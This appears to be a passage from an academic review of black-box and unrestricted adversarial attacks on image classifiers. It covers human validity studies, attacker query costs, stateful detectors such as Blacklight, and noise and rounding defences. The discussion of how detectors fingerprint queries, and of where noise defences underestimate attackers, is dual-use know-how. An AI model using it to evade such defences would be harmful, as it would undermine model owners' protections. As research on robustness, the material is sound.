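Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, give a definition of an unrestricted adversarial example that researchers can test. People must rate the altered image as about as real as ordinary ones, the model must misclassify it, and it must keep its class:

argmax_y P_H(y | x) = argmax_y P_H(y | x′)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and P_H(y | x) is the share of people who assign class y to x. FID, LPIPS and SSIM don't estimate P_H.

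FID compares whole sets of images, so it can't detect swaps within a set. If an attack pairs each cat picture in a test set with a dog picture and swaps the two, FID is exactly 0 because the set still contains the same pictures, even though every swapped image has changed class.

SSIM and LPIPS measure how much an image differs from its original, but not whether the change alters its class. One or two short strokes can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8 while leaving most of the picture the same. An image can also keep its class and still score badly. NatADiff, a transfer attack that Chen and colleagues tested, generates a new picture of the same class instead of editing the original. Its mean SSIM is 0.18 and its mean LPIPS is 0.74, compared with 0.68 and 0.11 for ZO-SignSGD on diffusion codes.

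Counting images that change class as successes makes an attack look more efficient than it is. Suppose that 1 in 100 trial images fools the victim while keeping its class, and another 1 in 100 changes class and gets the correct new label. An attacker who draws trial images at random and stops at the first new label needs 50 queries on average, but half of the results are invalid, so each valid example takes 100 queries on average. In general, if q̄ is the average number of queries per reported success and v is the share of successes that keep their class, a valid example takes q̄/v queries on average.

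Researchers have to measure v on successful attacks because the search favours ambiguous images. *Defuse* (2021) reports that people agreed slightly less often about generated digits and house numbers when these came from regions that the classifier gets wrong.

### What human studies have found

In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), three people labelled each of 4,800 adversarial images made with StyleGAN. The majority label was correct for 99.7% of images when the attack changed StyleGAN's fine noise and for 98.7% when it changed the style, which controls coarser features. At these rates, correcting for invalid images would raise a query count by about 1%.

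The earlier *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Yang Song and colleagues, 2018) used five annotators per image. All five agreed on a label for only about half the images, with some variation between datasets. The images were not necessarily less clear. If each annotator independently chooses the right label 87% of the time, all five are right for 50% of images, but the majority is right for 98%.

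A majority vote can also hide ambiguity. *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023) had 60 people label 200 CIFAR-10 images and used the class with the most votes. With ten classes, an image can pass such a test even if fewer than half of people recognise its class. Reporting the share of votes for the original class would show how clear each image is.

*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) counts an attack as successful only if the classifier returns the target class while people still see the intended true class. The researchers collected 100 human judgements for each pair of true class and target class. Query counts for unrestricted attacks would be more meaningful if they used the same definition of success.

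Fazlija and colleagues studied whether images look altered, rather than whether they keep their class. Each of their 346 participants rated 50 unaltered ImageNet photographs and 50 images from one of six attacks, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The table also gives the Fréchet distance, computed like FID but with features from DINOv2, a newer network.

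| Attack | Method | Success rate | Rating, attacked images | Rating, real images | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1,329 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 548 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 147 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 696 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1,865 |
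| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 793 |

Fazlija and colleagues would have accepted a difference of 0.2 between attacked and real images, but the smallest they found was 1.1. Natural Color Fool ranks first and AdvPP last by Fréchet distance, but their positions are reversed in people's ratings.

Part of this reversal may come from the number of images. Fréchet distances tend to be too high for small sets, and AdvPP fooled the victim on only about 240 of 2,966 images, while Natural Color Fool did so on more than 2,700. Fazlija and colleagues also tested 15 measures that avoid this problem by comparing each image with its original, but even the most consistent one rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings.

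None of the six attacks is a query-based search over latent codes. Chen and colleagues report only automatic measures for their own search. They acknowledge that strong guidance towards the runner-up class can introduce features of that class, and this guidance raised LPIPS by 0.043 to 0.060. Without human labels, we can't tell how much of the query savings from guidance came from images that had begun to change class.

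A human study is fairly cheap. Fazlija and colleagues estimate about £215 per attack, including payments to people who fail the attention checks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could rate up to 2,966 images for about $5. For four attacks, it correctly classified 89% to 95% of the altered images as modified, but the figure was only 61% for ACA and 29% for AdvPP.

### Counts with and without a norm bound

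A small norm bound prevents most class changes, but human checks are still needed. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three members of the research group labelled 2,629 adversarial CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network. The images came from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The three also labelled the clean versions as a control. People misread some unaltered 32 × 32 images, so only the increase in errors is due to the attack.

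An unrestricted attacker can choose from far more images, including ordinary photographs of other classes. In the extreme case, sending a photograph of a dog instead of a cat changes the label with one query. A count of 300 queries without a bound therefore can't be compared directly with a count of 600 under a limit of 8/255. For a fair comparison, a researcher could impose the same bound on both attacks, or have people label the images from both and divide each attack's query count by the share of that attack's images that are valid.

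### What the attacker pays besides queries

Let F be the cost of collecting data and training a model, N the number of images the attacker wants to attack, and c₀ the cost of preparing each image. If each of the q queries has a price p and takes the attacker computing worth t, the cost per image is

F/N + c₀ + q·(p + t)

A gradient-free baseline has F = 0 and needs hardly any preparation, so a learned model has to save enough queries to make up the difference. In the untargeted ImageNet test by Bai and colleagues, NP-Attack used 298 fewer queries than Bandits on average. If training took 72 hours, the longest time they report, and the attacker used the model on 1,000 images, training would add 259 seconds per image. The model would be worthwhile only if avoiding one query were worth at least 0.87 seconds of computing. With 100,000 images, the threshold would fall to 0.009 seconds.

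Downloading a public model makes F almost zero, but leaves c₀ and t. Chen and colleagues' timings give a rough idea of both. When they doubled the limit from 360 to 720 queries, Latent-HSJA took another 44 seconds per image on an L40 graphics card, or 0.12 seconds per additional query. ZO-SignSGD, which spends most of its 12 seconds per image on preparation, took only 0.005 seconds per additional query. (This may be too low, because the search can stop before it reaches the limit.)

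This overhead is negligible if the victim is a slow or expensive online service. If the service accepts one query per second, 720 queries take 12 minutes, and the computing adds only 12 seconds. If the victim runs in an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own machine, queries take almost no time or money, and a simple attack with more queries may finish sooner.

Suya and colleagues therefore want researchers to consider running time as well as success rates. Comparisons of transfer attacks usually give each attack the same number of steps on the surrogate model. When Suya and colleagues instead gave each attack the same amount of time, the faster attacks could take more steps, and some reached higher success rates.

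### Data other than photographs

Public models are easiest to find for photographs. Suya and colleagues warn that suitable ones may not exist in other fields, especially those where security is critical. A model from a different field, such as one trained on ImageNet, is a weaker substitute because its training data have little in common with the victim model's.

There is indirect evidence that a good model would help with medical images. Bordt and colleagues' favourable results for tangent spaces included two medical datasets, but they measured gradients rather than query counts. An attacker would also first need enough scans to estimate the tangent space.

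Attacks on tabular data usually have fewer queries to save. The number of gradient queries falls by a factor of ρ²·m/n, which is at most m/n because ρ can't exceed 1. For a table with 30 numerical columns and a search space of 10 dimensions, that limit is a factor of three. Changing one column at a time already gives the full gradient with 31 queries. The formula doesn't apply to columns that hold categories, such as a person's occupation, because their values can't change in small steps.

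One second of sound recorded at 16 kHz has 16,000 values, so the possible saving is much larger. But the smooth patterns that work on photographs may not suit a speech recogniser, which has to respond to rapid vibrations. An attacker would have to find which patterns capture the recogniser's gradient.

### Detecting similar queries

The owner of a model can look for attacks in the queries it receives. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced this approach, using a neural network to recognise runs of unusually similar images. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a faster detector, which works as follows:

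1. Round every colour value to a coarse scale, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. List the values row by row and compute a hash of every run of, for example, 20 consecutive values. A hash is a number that stays the same for identical inputs and changes unpredictably for different ones. The calculation includes a secret value that the attacker doesn't know.
3. Sort the hashes by size and keep the top 50 as the image's fingerprint.
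4. Flag the query if its fingerprint shares more than a set number of hashes, such as 25, with any stored fingerprint.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs. Each colour value belongs to at most 20 of them, so changing one value affects less than 1% of the hashes, and the fingerprint hardly changes. If two images differ in a fraction d of their hashes, their fingerprints have about 50·(1 − d) hashes in common. A threshold of 25 therefore flags pairs that share more than about half their hashes.

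Hashing makes the search practical. According to *Blacklight*, comparing one ImageNet-sized query pixel by pixel with a million stored images took 23 minutes, whereas the time needed to look up hashes barely grows as more images are stored.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that detectors of this kind have reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. Saving queries doesn't necessarily help an attacker avoid detection, because two similar images are enough for a match. An attack that sends 100 similar images instead of 400 still gives the detector many chances to find a match.

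Ordinary users can send similar images too, such as stills from a surveillance camera. *Blacklight* reports that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ImageNet photographs, but random photographs are less alike than the images some users send. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar, which leads to false alarms when a detector compares images only in pairs.

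*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second check to reduce false alarms. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the victim's scores are related over time. Lee and colleagues expect no such relation for harmless camera stills. Their detector first finds groups of similar images and then looks for this pattern in the scores. It caught up to 100% of attack sequences and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless ones. Other leading detectors caught up to 97% of attack sequences and wrongly flagged up to 42% of harmless ones.

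Even a 6% false-positive rate could be too high in practice. If one sequence in 1,000 were an attack and the same rates applied, the detector would flag about 60 harmless sequences for every real attack. Banning the flagged accounts would punish many ordinary users, while rejecting only the flagged queries, as *Blacklight* recommends, would deny each of those users a few answers.

Some attacks have evaded earlier detectors, but *Blacklight* reports that its detector also catches the adaptive attacks tried against it. The standard attacks in the test were Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, SimBA and Square Attack, so the results don't show how well the detector would work against searches such as QEBA or LGC. Its argument also assumes a norm bound, which forces the attacker's images to end up close to the original. An unrestricted attack has no such bound, though it may still send many similar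 images while it searches.

### Noisy and rounded scores

Lee and colleagues describe adding noise to the scores, or truncating them, as an easy defence against score-based attacks. How well noise works depends on the attacker's search space. Suppose that the attacker compares the scores at x and x + σu, where u is a random direction of length 1. For a small step, the true difference is about σ(g·u), where g is the gradient. Its typical size is

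full space: σ‖g‖/√m

search space: σ‖Pg‖/√n = σρ‖g‖/√n

The difference is therefore ρ√(m/n) times as large in the search space, so the same amount of noise obscures it less. With QEBA's figures (m/n = 16 and ρ = 0.5), the difference is twice as large.

This increases the number of queries saved. Let K = ρ²·m/n be the saving without noise, and let R be the typical noise in the difference divided by the typical true difference in the full space. As long as there are far fewer probes than dimensions, noise multiplies the number of probes needed by 1 + R² in the full space and by 1 + R²/K in the search space. The saving becomes

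K · (1 + R²) / (1 + R²/K)

For K = 4 and R = 2, the saving rises from a factor of 4 to a factor of 10, and with very strong noise it approaches K², or 16. Noise still slows both attacks, but an owner who chooses the noise level by testing only full-space attacks will overestimate how well it protects against an attacker with a good search space.

Rounding has a similar effect. If the model rounds its scores to two decimal places, a true change of 0.0001 alters the rounded score in only about 1% of cases. Doubling the change raises this to 2%. Unlike noise, rounding gives the same answer each time the same query is sent, so an attacker learns nothing by repeating it.

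Neither defence affects label-only attacks if the predicted class stays the same. An owner who hides the scores entirely is better protected against targeted attacks, which succeed far less often with labels alone.

Changing the scores doesn't affect users who need only the label, but other users rely on the scores. For example, a clinic might send every case with a confidence below 0.90 to a doctor. If the noise added to the scores has a standard deviation of 0.01, a case with a true confidence of 0.91 would go to the doctor about 16% of the time. Rounding to two decimals makes scores of 0.334 and 0.331 look equal. Returning scores for only the top few classes affects these users less.

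### Randomized inputs

The owner can also change each image at random before classifying it, for example by adding noise to its pixels, which affects label-only attacks too. If the noise in each colour value has standard deviation ν, the score typically changes by ν‖g‖. A probe in a random direction of the full space must have length σ = ν√m to change the score as much, which is 3.9 for a 224 × 224 colour image and ν = 0.01. In QEBA's search space, a probe half as long is enough, because the advantage is again ρ√(m/n).

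Adding random noise to the input may give users different labels for the same picture. If the decision boundary is flat, noise with ν = 0.01 typically moves an image only 0.01 towards or away from it, so the noise mainly affects images already very close to the boundary. Stronger noise protects better but also obscures details the classifier needs. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, such noise mainly slowed attacks instead of stopping them.
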